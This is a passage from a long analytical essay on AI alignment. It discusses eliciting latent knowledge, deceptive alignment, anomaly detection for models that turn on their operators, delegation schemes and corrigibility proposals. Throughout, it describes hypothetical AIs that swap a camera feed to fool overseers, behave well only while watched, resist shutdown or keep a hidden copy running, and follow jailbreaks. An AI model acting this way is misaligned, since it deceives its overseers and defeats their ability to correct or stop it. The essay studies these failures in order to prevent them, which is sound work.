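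If H punishes the deceptions it discovers, the AI may learn not to deceive, or it may learn to predict better which deceptions H will discover. Staged tests have a similar weakness. A tester who secretly knows where the diamond is can give the AI a chance to swap the feed and see whether it refuses, but an AI that aims at verdicts will also refuse if it suspects that someone is watching.

None of this shows that training on verdicts produces an AI that wants verdicts. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* warns against equating a system's motives with the objective that shaped it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet people don't generally try to maximise it. An AI might likewise come to care about diamonds even though its reward depended on pictures of them. The inequality shows only that the reward gives builders no reason to expect the AI to care about diamonds.

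This is the same ambiguity that underlies ELK, but between two goals instead of two reporters. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues already addresses part of this problem, since its proof also compares goals.

The problem of motive is harder in one respect. A predictor has to represent the swapped feed in some form to predict the video, so an honest reporter has something to report. Nothing similar guarantees that a trained agent has the goal of serving H's wants. It might instead have a goal unrelated to either wants or verdicts, and behave well in training because doing so serves that goal. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*.

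A solution to ELK would still help a lot. If H could learn about the recording before giving a verdict, H would mark Plan B down, and wants and verdicts would agree in many more situations. Christiano and colleagues hope to use roughly this approach to build a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise. They acknowledge that even a perfect reward would leave a danger, because an AI could earn it throughout training and then seek power once deployed.

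### How ELK's techniques bear on deceptive models

Christiano and colleagues expect the techniques needed for ELK to apply fairly directly to deceptive alignment. In both cases, researchers want a regulariser that favours an honest policy over another with the same loss. They also suggest extracting what a successful agent would know, in a form people can use, and letting people with AI assistance decide what to do with it, which would avoid the choice between agents. Christiano's interest in translation grew out of this idea. If an agent cares about something that is simple only in its own model of the world, people who have that model but cannot interpret it cannot tell whether the agent's plans are dangerous.

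Most of their report deals with predictors that do not pursue goals, and they write that they have very little idea how hard ELK will be for a model that has learned to optimise. That case might be straightforward once the translation problem is solved, or it might contain most of the difficulty. They could not say whether translation made up 50% or 5% of what remained of ELK. One worry is that a powerful model can probably identify which inputs could have appeared in its training, so it could answer honestly on those and do anything on the rest.

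Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, described this kind of model on the podcast AXRP (2023) as one that keeps checking whether it could get away with murder. In training the answer is always no, so the model never misbehaves, and its builders learn little from that record about what it will do when the answer is yes.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes looking for a change in the cause of good behaviour. Researchers would first explain why a model predicts a diamond on camera when nobody has tampered with anything. The explanation might be that light keeps bouncing off the same stable object. They would then check whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction on a new input. It would fail if a robber had swapped the diamond for a replica, even though the picture would look the same.

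ARC hopes that the same method could expose a deceptive model. During training, such a model always decides to answer honestly, so its answers vary with its beliefs about the world. When it turns against its operators, its answers start to vary with its strategy instead. If that change set off an alarm, people could shut the model down and retrain it. The proposal requires a precise account of what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour, which ARC did not yet have.

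A former ARC researcher doubts that the alarm would sound, because a model that has always done whatever would gain it power is arguably acting for its usual reason when it betrays its operators. If "usual reason" is defined more narrowly, the alarm may also sound for harmless novelties, such as a thief using an unfamiliar drill.

The objection seems right about motive, but an AI that aims at H's verdict might still set off the alarm in the vault. On the night of the swap, as on any other night, it acts because H will approve. But the approval comes about differently that night, because it no longer depends on the diamond being there. A method that detected this difference could stop Plan B without establishing what the AI was trying to do.

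## How much translation is enough

H's desire to keep a diamond in a vault is unusually simple. H also wants good friendships, a fair society and a worthwhile life, and nobody can say what would count as any of these in a world that has changed beyond recognition. If an AI had to translate all of these wants before it could serve H, we would have little hope of building such an AI. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow ELK, which covers only clear questions that H already understands, would be enough.

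### Leaving the hard questions for later

They argue that an AI doesn't have to know what people ultimately want if it keeps them safe and gives them room to become wiser, because people can work that out later and tell it. In the meantime, it only has to understand fairly plain matters, such as whether people are alive, healthy and fed. These concepts have borderline cases, but those cases don't arise in a world that is going well. If it has become unclear whether somebody is alive, something has probably gone wrong already, so the AI can avoid that outcome without deciding whether the person is alive.

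H mostly needs to learn from a reporter why things look fine. Suppose the AI predicts that a camera will show H's family eating dinner next year. The ordinary explanation is that they are well and the camera works. But somebody might have replaced the camera's data, hired actors, built lookalike machines or put tiny computers in charge of the family's neurons. Each of these takes extra work, because a fake family could look like almost anything unless someone made it look right. A narrow reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from all the others, but it doesn't have to explain the trick. If H could never follow the mechanism, Christiano and colleagues would accept "it just happened by chance" as an account of it, but not "your family is fine".

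If doctors offer to copy a dying woman's mind onto a computer, she has to decide now whether the copy would be her. The procedure that Christiano and his co-authors propose would let her pass that decision to someone she trusts, but it wouldn't settle what it means for her to "survive".

### Choosing who decides next

H cannot use narrow ELK to ask how good the consequences of an action would be, since the answer may depend on ideas that H doesn't have. Christiano and colleagues replace this with a smaller question: whom would H trust to decide next? Usually the answer is some version of H a day later. In a simple world without chance, the procedure runs as follows:

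1. The AI predicts the worlds that its possible actions would lead to. In one it locks the door tonight and in another it doesn't, so there are at least two possible versions of tomorrow's H.
2. Today's H asks what happens to each of them over the next 24 hours. One eats dinner and the other misses a meal, so H prefers the first. H makes such comparisons across all the worlds and picks a favourite, H₁.
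3. H₁ picks a favourite, H₂, from the same set of worlds. H₁ doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict what H₁ would ask and choose.
4. H₂ picks H₃, and so on for a long time.
5. The AI takes the action that, by its prediction, the last person in the chain would like best.

Let $D$ be the set of candidates, $v_t(d)$ how much $H_t$ would like to delegate to candidate $d$, and $w(a)$ how much the last delegate would like action $a$. Then

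$$H_{t+1}=\arg\max_{d\in D} v_t(d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad a^*=\arg\max_a w(a)$$

Nobody in the chain judges anything far beyond their own understanding, but the last delegate may understand much that today's H does not.

The proposal depends on four assumptions. Keeping people safe and fairly happy must be relatively easy, even while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open. People must be content for AIs to look after the basics, by present moral standards, and otherwise wait for people to figure out what is good. The AI's reasoning about what people want and what future people will say must be at least as good as the proposal's. The people in the chain must be basically reasonable.

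Small errors could accumulate. If each choice has a chance $\varepsilon$ of causing an error the chain cannot recover from, the chain survives $n$ choices with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Over ten years of daily choices, or about 3,650, it survives 69% of the time with an error rate of one in 10,000, and less than 3% of the time with one in 1,000. These estimates are too pessimistic if later delegates can repair earlier mistakes. Christiano and colleagues add that people already live with this risk, because each day's choices help determine who will choose tomorrow.

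They expect an AI to see that distant people will be unhappy if they end up powerless, but not to predict those people's opinions in any detail. This takes little knowledge of their values. The long chain of delegates isn't an extra burden either, since an AI seeking power for itself would also have to plan for future copies of itself, which would plan for further copies.

The real world involves chance, so each H would have to choose a probability distribution over successors, and someone would have to combine the preferences of many possible people at every step. A later H might also find there is no food tonight and wish the AI had acted differently last week. The AI ought to take that complaint into account now, which complicates the procedure further.

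### Keeping up with other AIs

The first two assumptions are roughly what Christiano calls the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Under this assumption, whatever plan an AI with its own goals might use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can use an analogous plan to gain a similar amount of *flexible influence*, meaning money, knowledge and other things useful for many goals. The name comes from game theory. In games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too.

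Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with its own goals controls 1%. The people could divide into 99 equal groups, each copying the AI's plan, and expect to end up with about 99% of the influence, even if they didn't yet know what they wanted to use it for. If they can't copy the plan as effectively as the AI carries it out, AIs that already know what they want may take over the future while people are still deciding what they want.

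Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects its user's short-term preferences will also respect the user's mistakes, and so will lose to an AI that doesn't. Christiano replied that he meant preferences closer to "make me money, and make sure that I stay in control of it", interpreted as the user would interpret them on reflection, than to "start a car company, I hear those are profitable". This leaves the AI free to choose a better business, but it also makes the result depend more on how the AI understands "in control".

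Strategy-stealing can also fail within a single AI that is better at some tasks than at others. Developers can easily train an AI to increase a bank balance, but training one to protect H's ability to think clearly would be much harder, because nobody knows how to measure that. H might then grow rich but be unable to use the money wisely. The case for delay therefore works only if "H is thinking clearly" can be translated about as well as "H has money".

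### Machines that H has no word for

Even a perfect translation leaves things out. Suppose the AI's plan involves building tiny machines that correspond to nothing in H's ontology. The direct translator drops them, just as it dropped the bacteria earlier. When H asks whether people are in control, the translated answer is yes, even though the machines could easily overpower everyone and computers made from them are steering events.

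Christiano first expected this to be a severe problem. He later tentatively concluded that it probably isn't one, as long as H's AI is otherwise competitive with its rivals. He reasoned that events people cannot understand are a problem only if they have consequences people can understand. The strength of this argument depends on what the machines do.

If they make Alice ill, H can see her coughing and reject the plan without knowing the cause.

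H's task is harder if the machines influence people's decisions. Suppose 1,000 of H's decisions would normally be as random as coin tosses, but the machines nudge H's neurons so that 600 of them favour making paperclips. Each decision looks random, and a narrow reporter may report that it was. But a fair coin would produce a result that lopsided less than once in a billion attempts, so H could notice the pattern without knowing about the machines. To do so, H would have to ask about the whole series, and the AI would have to know which choices lead to paperclips decades later. Christiano argues that an AI able to cause or prevent such a scheme must have reasoned about its long-term effects, and that H needs a translation of that reasoning, not of the machines. If the machines' own computers do the reasoning, the AI must either understand why the machines will act as they do or simulate them,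 and a reporter could translate that instead.

The machines might also do nothing unless H tries to switch the AI off. Until H tries, nothing that happens looks wrong in H's terms. H could ask what *would* happen after an attempt to switch it off, but that question is about a situation that may never arise. Christiano and colleagues do not expect narrow ELK to reveal machines that sit in people's neurons without doing much.

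Finally, the machines' computations might contain minds that suffer, as in Dai's example of mindcrime. A wiser H would be horrified, and in principle the last delegate's horror would count against building the machines. But the AI would have to predict that horror, and the proposal does not rely on predictions that detailed. By the time H's successors understood what was happening, the minds would already have suffered. Christiano's claim is therefore more convincing about whether people can stay safe and keep thinking than about everything they might come to care about.

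Vincent Conitzer raises a related worry in *Ant-Aligned Humans*, that human concepts may be too limited to give a superintelligent AI useful guidance. He imagines humans who do what ants want, as defined by the ants' own concepts. In one scenario, the humans work on bridges and defence and never investigate the world scientifically. Delegation partly answers this worry, because H's successors can learn new concepts and hand over to people who have learned more, which ants cannot do. But H's progress then depends on how fast people can learn.

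### Strawberries, ships and bad air

Some wants have no determinate translation, because there are several reasonable ways to extend H's concept and nothing about H settles which is right. Stuart Armstrong calls the task of extending concepts sensibly to new situations "concept extrapolation". AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) includes the example of what happens to the concept of "mass" when someone learns special relativity. Physicists have used the word for two quantities, one of which grows as an object speeds up while the other stays the same. Someone who wants a parcel to have a mass under two kilograms has never had to choose between them, and still doesn't have to when the parcel is in a delivery van, because the two quantities are almost equal at that speed.

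Suppose H asks for a strawberry on a plate and the AI assembles one from scratch. Christiano and colleagues don't require a reporter to say whether it is really a strawberry, because H's concept of a strawberry doesn't settle which arrangements of atoms count. But H can ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another strawberry, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The assembled one has no such history, and a narrow reporter must not claim that it does. The reporter could acceptably answer, "Something beyond your understanding happened."

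In the ship of Theseus puzzle, people replace a ship's planks one by one until none of the originals is left. A narrow reporter's answers needn't settle whether it is still the same ship. But as with the replaced chair, they must not hide whether the ship looks the same because shipwrights chose similar planks or because a thief swapped the whole ship for a copy.

Miasma is an even looser concept. It roughly corresponds to something real when infection spreads through the air in a room, but to nothing in particular when guests catch the same virus from a door handle.

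| Case | A want that narrow translation can serve | A want that it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | a strawberry picked from an ordinary plant | an assembled object that counts as a strawberry |
| Ship | no one secretly swaps the ship | it stays the same ship after every plank has changed |
| Miasma | the guests don't fall ill | no miasma, when the illness spreads by touch |

An AI that chooses between outcomes often needs to find only one that clearly satisfies H. If H asks for a strawberry, the AI can buy one without working out which of all possible objects count as strawberries. This fails when every available outcome is doubtful. If the ship's last original planks are rotting, the AI can replace them or let the ship sink, and no translation determines which of these preserves the ship. The AI can only keep both options open for as long as possible and let H decide.

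### Manipulation that H cannot see

The marketer whose advertisement turned H into a paperclip maker exposes a gap in delegation, because narrow ELK does not reveal the trick and everyone in the chain looks well. The proposed remedy was averaging. Suppose H would have been equally happy to see any of 1,000 advertisements. The version of H who saw the marketer's advertisement rates a paperclip future at 100, and each of the other 999 rates it at −1. The average is

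$$\frac{100-999}{1000}\approx -0.9$$

so the AI rejects that future without having detected any manipulation.

The same arithmetic can give a terrible answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people stay sane only in the air they are adapted to, and that slightly different air drives them mad too slowly for anyone to notice. If H is indifferent between 1,000 mixtures of air and only ten of them keep people sane, the average mostly reflects the judgement of people who have gone mad. The rule therefore needs an exception for conditions close to those in which humans have always lived. An exception for whatever happens by default would not work, because the default might include somebody else's manipulation.

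The AI might also find it easier to make H's successors happy with its work than to do the work well, especially if the work is making money in a competitive market. Christiano and colleagues would have each possible future judged by people from a different one, not by the people living in it. Bob's delight in his conspiracy videos would then not count in favour of the world in which the AI had converted him. But the outside judges may not want the same things as the people whose world they are judging, and it is not settled how to allow for that.

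Averaging also requires *counterfactuals*, facts about what would have happened if something had gone differently. When the AI is choosing between its own actions, it predicts their results anyway. When the danger comes from someone else, such as the marketer, the AI has to consider what else that person could have shown H. It may know that a clever marketer is involved without knowing any of the advertisements the marketer considered. Christiano and his co-authors hope that the AI could get the counterfactuals from the same abstract reasoning it uses to predict a rival's success, but they think it fairly plausible that this will remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow ELK.

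### Where would the values come from?

Another objection is that a method for answering narrow questions could be extended to answer broad ones. Suppose an algorithm could take a predictor, along with people's correct yes-or-no answers on a set of easy cases, and produce a reporter. The reporter is guaranteed never to answer yes when the truth is no, and to answer yes correctly in at least one case outside the easy set. That case can then join the easy set, and the algorithm can run again. If the process never gets stuck, it ends with a reporter that is right about everything, including situations nobody has ever thought about.

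But extending a concept to new situations often depends on what people want it for. Suppose a paragliding event distinguishes licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, and a very experienced foreign pilot arrives without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably extend the category in several ways, and they choose one that suits their purposes. Or suppose surgery turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Its organs all look normal, but it starves because it cannot digest any food on Earth. A diamond turned into its mirror image is still good. The same change matters for "is the dog healthy?" but not for "is the diamond in the vault?" because people want different things from dogs and diamonds. If the labels were only plain facts, it is unclear where the reporter would have learned this. The argument's proponents suspect that no algorithm could give both guarantees from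 limited data, though they have not found a formal contradiction.

The repeated step is the weakest part of the argument. It cannot create information that was missing from the original answers and the predictor, and it can keep improving the reporter forever without extending it to any interesting new cases. Suppose the reporter has to judge whether a Hungarian essay is about astrology, and the easy set contains only essays below a certain length. Each round could extend the reporter to slightly longer essays by ignoring one more blank space at the end. Every round would meet the guarantee, but the reporter would never learn to judge essays that are longer because they contain more words.

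A narrow reporter may also decline to answer unclear questions. The proponents reply that knowing when to decline also requires knowing what people value, because someone who has never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing unclear about the dog. This is a good reply if H asks only whether the dog is healthy. But under delegation, H also considers the people who will exist next month, one of whom has a dead dog. The AI can learn what it needs to know from that person's complaint, as we would expect from Christiano's claim about consequences. So the AI can get information about values from a model of H, even if the labelled answers contained none, as long as it can describe the results to that model correctly.

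Ordinary consequences will not settle every case. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that extending concepts such as honesty, harm and manipulation to radically new situations requires the kind of reflection that humans would endorse, and that this reflection may not lead to one objectively correct answer. An AI could reason flawlessly about such a concept and still extend it in a way that H would reject.

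### Concepts that are good enough

Perhaps an AI doesn't need to get every case right. In an earlier essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith compares two AIs. One refuses to lie because it cares about honesty. The other cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs in some other cases. The second AI is safe if the two concepts also match on the options it actually meets. Similarly, two people may disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical act would be honest, and still both be trustworthy in an unusual situation at work.

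Carlsmith draws a comparison with image classifiers. They classify most new photographs of cats correctly, even though researchers can fool them with altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person. Recognising cats takes a less exact concept than producing the most catlike image possible, because a search for the extreme case is much more likely to expose the concept's flaws. He thinks refusing forbidden actions is closer to recognising cats.

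An approximate concept of a safe plan is much safer as a check on a few ordinary plans than as a filter on an enormous search. Suppose an AI's concept wrongly accepts one unsafe plan in a million. If the AI checks ten unsafe plans, the chance that it accepts any of them is about one in 100,000. If it checks ten million, it will accept about ten, and if those ten also seem to have the best results, it will choose one of them.

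Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI pursuing a long-term goal may look for ways around whatever its concepts forbid. Its concept of lying might also stop applying properly when its picture of the world changes, as a concept defined in Newtonian terms might after a move to quantum mechanics. His comparison with classifiers sets aside AIs that deliberately behave well in tests, which cat classifiers don't do. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which people can still partly supervise and restrict, and which could help make later systems safer. He calls relying on powerful AIs with strange, poorly understood motives an "extremely scary situation" and thinks people should try extremely hard to avoid it.

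The human simulator is a poor candidate for a good-enough concept because its errors fall on exactly the plans we will find by searching for ones that look good to H.

Limiting the questions doesn't remove this difficulty, because the human simulator and the direct translator can disagree even about where the diamond is. Delegation needs the direct translator from the first step, when H compares two possible versions of tomorrow. In one H eats dinner, and in the other H is dead and somebody has faked a video of the meal. The human simulator reports a good dinner in both, so today's H might choose the second and leave the next decision to a future H who won't exist.

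## Whether obedience, correction and asking avoid the translation

An AI that accepted correction, followed instructions and asked when in doubt might serve H without a map from its whole world model to H's. People often manage helpers whose work they don't understand. For example, a restaurant owner who can't cook can still change the menu, tell the chef to stop, and insist that the chef ask before any large purchase. But the AI would still have to find in its own model any of H's concepts that it relied on, such as "stop", "in control" and "what I meant".

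### Correction as one of H's wants

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to alter it or shut it down. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses the word more broadly, for an AI that also helps H find out whether H built the right AI, stay informed about what the AI is doing, and stay in control of H's resources.

Christiano expects an *act-based agent*, which serves H's short-term preferences, to behave this way if H wants it to. One of those preferences is presumably that the agent should be corrigible, so it turns off when H presses the button simply because H prefers that. Other researchers had argued that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to resist changes to that goal. Christiano replies that an act-based agent is an exception, since H has preferences about whether it resists.

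This seems to require only a small translation. An AI needs only a rough model of people to predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press "off", and that they don't want it to lie to them. Suppose the AI chooses actions by predicting H's answer to "how happy would you be if I did this?" If it is considering an action because the action would mislead H, it can easily predict that H will object. Christiano thinks it is easier to tell whether a person is being misled than to work out how to mislead them, and not just for human minds. He therefore expects smarter AIs to judge this correctly more often.

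He also claims that corrigibility has a broad *basin of attraction*, meaning that an agent that starts out roughly corrigible tends to become more so. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so a mistake in those preferences persists. A corrigible agent with only a rough idea of H's preferences still knows that H would want that idea improved, so it helps improve it. Its designers therefore only need to make it corrigible enough to start within the basin. Christiano contrasts this with an agent that has its own copy of H's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. A slight error in the copy could make that agent and H adversaries.

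Jenner guessed that something like his type argument would still apply to an AI that relied on corrigibility. The commenter who had proposed the second planner thought it would apply far less, because with a large enough basin it should be obvious what to do even if nobody can infer all of H's values. That seems right about the amount of translation, since the AI no longer needs H's ideas about friendship or a fair society.

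However, as with Millie and the contaminated milk, H's predicted answer depends on what the AI tells the simulated H. To answer Christiano's easy question, the AI must compare what H believes about the diamond with where the diamond is. That requires a direct translation, though only of the facts that H might be wrong about. This translation may be easy for a capable AI to compute, but training on H's ratings doesn't favor an AI that uses it.

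### What "in control" has to mean

Wei Dai asked Christiano how literally he meant all this. Christiano answered that "remain in control", "become better informed" and even "shut down" have to mean what H would mean by them on reflection.

Dai pointed out that the AI may resist when H tries to shut it down if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that H would on reflection want it to keep running. Christiano granted that people might want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a safeguard, even where they would not prefer it on reflection.

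An AI that obeys the literal button needs much less translation, but the button also protects H less. The AI could go silent while a copy of it keeps running on a rented server, and H would see a dead screen and conclude that the AI had shut down. An AI that understood what H meant by "shut down" would stop the copy too.

Control is harder still. Dai gives the example of someone who hears an argument, perhaps from their own AI, and changes their mind. They may have lost control without realising it. Suppose an AI's concept of "H is in control" is really "H believes that H is in control". The AI will look for improvements, as Christiano predicts, but it will judge them by that concept, so it will make H feel more and more secure, and H won't complain.

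Being in the basin will correct this AI only if it passes the change-of-course test. An AI that is mistaken about H's wants will revise its concept, but one that aims at H's feeling of security has no reason to. Christiano told Dai that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and that the main way the plan could fail seemed to be that the AI would not be trying.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that training could keep such a motive in place. He accepts that an AI would stay corrigible if people had a perfect meter for corrigibility and adjusted the AI whenever the reading fell. But corrigibility depends partly on why the AI does things, and nobody can measure that. Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) adds in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* that testers can verify a fact about behaviour only by trying every input, so they would need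 to understand the mechanism inside the model instead.

Without a meter, the AI has to monitor itself, and Byrnes illustrates how that could fail. An AI that tries to do whatever its supervisor wants learns from psychology books how much she loves her best friend, and comes to care about the friend too. It then imagines the supervisor trying to hurt the friend one day, and resolves to disobey her if that happens. It is no longer fully corrigible, even though it never believed anything false about her present wishes.

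Rohin Shah replied that any goal can drift like this, so the story is no special reason to be pessimistic about corrigibility. Byrnes agreed, but said that people were relying on the basin of attraction around corrigibility to solve the drift problem. Shah's reply is a good defence of corrigibility as a choice of goal, but it doesn't provide a way to get a trustworthy report of why the AI acted, which people would want from ELK.

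### A concept that an accurate model may lack

Byrnes (2026) raises a different problem in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He argues that people picture free will as a cause that has no causes of its own. If a colleague lies to H about what a button does and H presses it, we trace the act back to the colleague's will and say the colleague manipulated H. An AI that models H in detail will find causes behind all of H's decisions, including the ones H calls free. The better its model, the less sense it can make of the difference between manipulating H and advising H.

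Byrnes looked for a more exact definition but found none that suited his purposes. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had suggested penalising an AI for any change in H's values compared with what they would be if the AI did nothing. Harms admitted that this would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts can also change what a person wants, though he later said he may have overstated this.

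Byrnes also rejects the idea that the AI should inform H without caring what H ends up believing or wanting, because nobody can explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands it. The antiques dealer, for example, cannot explain hallmarks to the daughter without caring what she believes afterwards. The same would be true of an honest reporter.

The problem is worst for persuasion that uses only true statements. The AI can recognise a lie or a faked video just by noticing that H has a false belief, which requires no theory of free will. Much of corrigibility might be definable this way, but "H changed H's mind freely" may have no direct translation.

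### Making correction the only goal

Harms would make corrigibility an AI's only goal, since he does not expect it to emerge just from training the AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) describe an AI whose overriding aim is to help its principal, their word for the operator, understand, guide, correct and control it. It has no values of its own to protect. If the principal tells it to throw away all the food in the pantry and it gives the good tins to a food bank, Potham and Harms count that as a failure, because it was pursuing something other than the principal's power to direct it.

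In one of their examples, the AI finds the refrigerator door open and doesn't know whether the principal wants it open. Closing it by mistake is reversible, since the principal can warm the food up later, but leaving it open by mistake would spoil the food permanently. So the AI closes the door and tells the principal.

The AI reached this decision without knowing what the principal wanted, but it had to know that spoiled food matters. Closing the door also irreversibly rearranges air molecules, a change the AI rightly ignores. It can tell which irreversible changes count as losses only by using the principal's concepts, and it will have more trouble with losses the principal has no word for.

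Harms also tried to define corrigibility mathematically, and has since written that the attempt "failed catastrophically". He still expects a nearly corrigible AI to help people make it more corrigible. But he thinks there may also be an opposite tendency, and says he doesn't know which would be stronger.

### What a correction channel can carry

A recent proposal makes almost any goal corrigible without defining control or manipulation. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from an agent that can refuse corrections at no cost. The agent predicts how well each action $a$ would serve its original goal if it took that action and refused any correction. Call this prediction $Q(a,\text{refuse})$. Its new reward is this prediction plus a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting corrections:

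$$R(a,\text{refuse})=Q(a,\text{refuse}) \qquad R(a,\text{accept})=Q(a,\text{refuse})+\delta$$

The agent cares only about this immediate reward. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 by the original goal, disconnecting the off switch costs 1, and H is about to ask the agent to stop. Let $\delta$ be 0.5:

| Action | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone and ignore H | **10** | 10 |
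| Disconnect the switch and ignore H | 9 | 9 |
| Disconnect the switch, but stop if a request arrives | 9 | 9.5 |
| Leave the switch alone and stop when H asks | 0 | **10.5** |

The original agent ignores H, while the new one leaves the switch working and obeys it. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, under a condition on how the environment responds to the agent's goals, it does not reduce performance before a correction arrives. The 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that such goals lead the agent to allow overrides in the middle of an action.

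The proof assumes a correction channel exists. Designers decide which signals count as proper, and the model records whether somebody sent such a signal and whether it changed the agent's goal. Designers also have to make sure the agent loses something by disrupting the channel, because the new reward doesn't otherwise discourage it from blocking signals.

In the vault, this would remove one motive for deceiving H but not the other. The AI would no longer fake the camera feed to stop H from correcting it, since it could refuse the correction without losing anything. But suppose its original goal is H's approval of the video. Plan B, which swaps the feed, serves that goal better than Plan A, which guards the diamond, so the transformed AI still chooses Plan B. It would stop as soon as H pressed the button, but H has no reason to press it because the swapped feed shows a diamond.

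In *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a 2025 account of the same idea, Hudson imagines an AI that wants only paperclips and is partway through taking over the world. If the AI is corrigible, someone can stop it by saying "please stop", but they have to notice the takeover first. Hudson acknowledges that the AI's original goal would have to make it keep people informed, and that if its tasks are beyond human understanding, people will not be able to say what its new goal should be.

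### Doing what H meant just now

Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, predicts in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) that developers will give the first artificial general intelligences (AGIs) the central goal of following instructions, or of doing what the operator means and checking. This is simpler because developers don't have to specify human values precisely. The AI has to work out only what one person meant by one instruction, and an instruction such as "shut down so that we can retrain you" is much more definite than anything humanity as a whole intends.

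Herd admits that following the spirit of every instruction perfectly would take a perfect understanding of H's values. He argues that some error is tolerable because H can add detail, answer questions and correct the result.

He also describes ways the idea could fail. An AI that cares only about its latest instruction has a reason to stop H from replacing that instruction. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he suggests ranking the AI's goals so that shutting down when told to comes first, staying open to new instructions second, and carrying out the current instruction third. He says this feels like a "clumsy hack", but expects that developers might try it.

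A critic argued in October 2025 that aligning an AI with its developers' intent is incoherent. If the developers say "optimise this processor", the AI must decide how far to go and what to sacrifice for it. It can ask, but the answer will be ambiguous too, and it must eventually stop asking and act. To resolve every ambiguity and conflict as the developers would endorse, it would have to work out what they would want if they knew more and thought longer. On this view, intent alignment either becomes full alignment with people's considered values or fails.

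The critic's hardest case is a disgruntled programmer who takes over the official channel for instructions. If the AI ignores the programmer, it must have another way to find out what the developers intend, and they can't easily inspect it. If the AI obeys, it either can't recognise a hijacking or doesn't much care what its real developers want.

Herd agreed about long-term intentions, since people have few of them, but replied that following instructions as someone meant them still seemed coherent. On hijacking, he had already listed as an open problem how an AI should recognise its principal as impersonations improve. He had no good solution and wasn't sure how serious the problem was. He worried more about *jailbreaking*, in which users talk a model into ignoring its restrictions, because training an AI to follow instructions may make it follow anyone's.

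The hijacking shows that "H sent this message" is a latent variable. It doesn't show that intent is incoherent, since a bank clerk who spots a forged cheque can say clearly what the customer did and didn't intend. Suppose a forged order to delete some backups passes every check that H could run, but the AI detects from tiny network delays that it came from another machine. A direct translator would report that H didn't send it, while a human simulator would report that H did, because any human auditor would say so. Testers can stage a forgery by putting a stranger at the keyboard, but they can teach the AI to reject only forgeries that they can recognise themselves.

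The critic's complaint about inspection is persuasive here. If the AI refuses the order and cites network delays, H has to decide whether to believe it, because an AI looking for an excuse to disobey could give the same reason.

### Packing for a holiday

H can also give a genuine and perfectly clear instruction for something H wants only as a means to something else. Christiano describes act-based agents as serving people's short-term *instrumental* preferences, which are of this kind.

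*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how badly an AI can do if it treats such preferences as final. Its example has three states, which we can picture as an ordinary day, a day of packing and a day on holiday. H values them at 0, −1 and 100. After a holiday, ordinary life resumes, and each ordinary day has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to packing. A full cycle then lasts 102 days on average and is worth 99 to H, or about 0.97 a day.

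Suppose the AI has seen that H readily packs when a trip comes up, and has concluded that a day of packing is worth 5. By its own figures, the usual cycle is worth $105/102$, or about 1.03 a day, while packing every day is worth 5. So it keeps H packing forever. H never takes a trip and gets −1 a day, the worst average possible in this example.

The AI's error is a mixture of two quantities. Let $r(s)$ be how much H values state $s$ for its own sake, and $V(s)$ how good H's prospects are from there, compared with an ordinary day. For packing, $V$ is about 97, because a holiday comes next. The AI has learned

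$$\hat r(s)=(1-\beta)\,r(s)+\beta\,V(s)$$

With these numbers, packing is worth about 5 when β is 0.06, and any β much above 0.02 is enough to keep H at home. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any mixture, however small, if the final reward is large and rare enough. They also show how an AI could learn the wrong values. A common training method assumes that people choose only by what they are getting now, but people also choose partly by what they expect to happen later. If they compare single steps in this way, the method learns $V$ instead of $r$, even with unlimited data.

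The proof of disaster covers only this three-state world, though the paper predicts similar trouble wherever the best states are rare and the useful steps towards them are easy to repeat. The proof also assumes an AI that maximises what it has learned without further feedback, whereas H would surely tell a real assistant to stop packing. The AI has misunderstood what H wants, and one question would probably have corrected it. This is not a translation error, since the AI knows exactly where H and the suitcase are.

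### When a question is worth asking

The factors that Christiano thinks should decide whether an AI asks fit into a simple rule. Let $p$ be its confidence that it is about to do what H wants, $L$ the loss to H if it is wrong, and $c$ the cost of the question. If H's answer would settle the matter, the AI should ask when

$$(1-p)\,L>c$$

Suppose H loses 6 points if the AI buys the wrong fruit and 1 point if it phones from the shop to ask. If the AI is 80% sure that H wants oranges, the expected loss from buying them without asking is 1.2 points, so it should call. If it is 90% sure, the expected loss is only 0.6 points, so it should buy them without calling.

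Potham and Harms give a business example. The principal says "maximise company profits", and the AI asks over what period, within what limits, and whether it should point out possible harm to others. Each answer rules out outcomes the principal never had in mind. They also want the AI to ask for advice before it does anything irreversible.

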